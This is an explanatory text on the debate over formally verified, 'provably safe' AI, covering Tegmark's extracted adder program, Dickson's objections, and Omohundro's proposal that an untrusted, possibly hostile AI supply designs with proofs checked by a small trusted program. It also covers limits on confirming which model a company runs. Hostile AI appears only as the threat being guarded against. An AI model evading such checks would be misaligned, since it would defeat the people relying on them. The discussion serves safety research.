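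In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a program that extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. His group then proved that the Python version adds any numbers correctly. A user could run the Python version instead of the network, without having to verify the weights. This works only if a computer can extract a program that does what the network does.

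Andrew Dickson's first objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) resembles Fetzer's. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world itself. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs but could not guarantee the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

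Dickson thinks the threats people fear most are even harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. With misinformation, the problem is defining harm, because a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context, and nobody has an exact definition that covers such cases.

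One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a version of the proposal that nobody had made. A DNA-synthesis machine might only need a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens, not that its products are harmless in every possible way. The correction is fair, and the narrower property looks much easier to achieve, but it protects people only from sequences that somebody has thought to forbid.

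In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, Steve Omohundro, who had written a paper on provable safety with Tegmark, argued like CSER that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible. He added that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday matter. Another commenter answered that engineers can't derive most practical models from that theory and have to rely on measurements. For example, someone who knew only the basic equations could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure.

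Omohundro's main aim is to protect computers and other infrastructure from hostile AI. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof that the design meets a specification, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Nobody would have to understand or verify the AI itself. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of someone with a doctorate by 2026. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help enough with models and specifications.

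A commenter who likes this kind of proof noted that a programmer can prove that a program always behaves as intended, but that it is much harder to prove that a series of its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every way in which other systems can fail, even though those systems are all software. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly supports verified software but argues that it can't replace other AI safety work.

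Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Checking a DNA synthesiser might mean taking it apart to look for defects and hidden changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can check the proof but can't know whether the company is running the model the proof describes. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous inspections, with access to hardware and code that the leading AI companies would be unlikely to allow.
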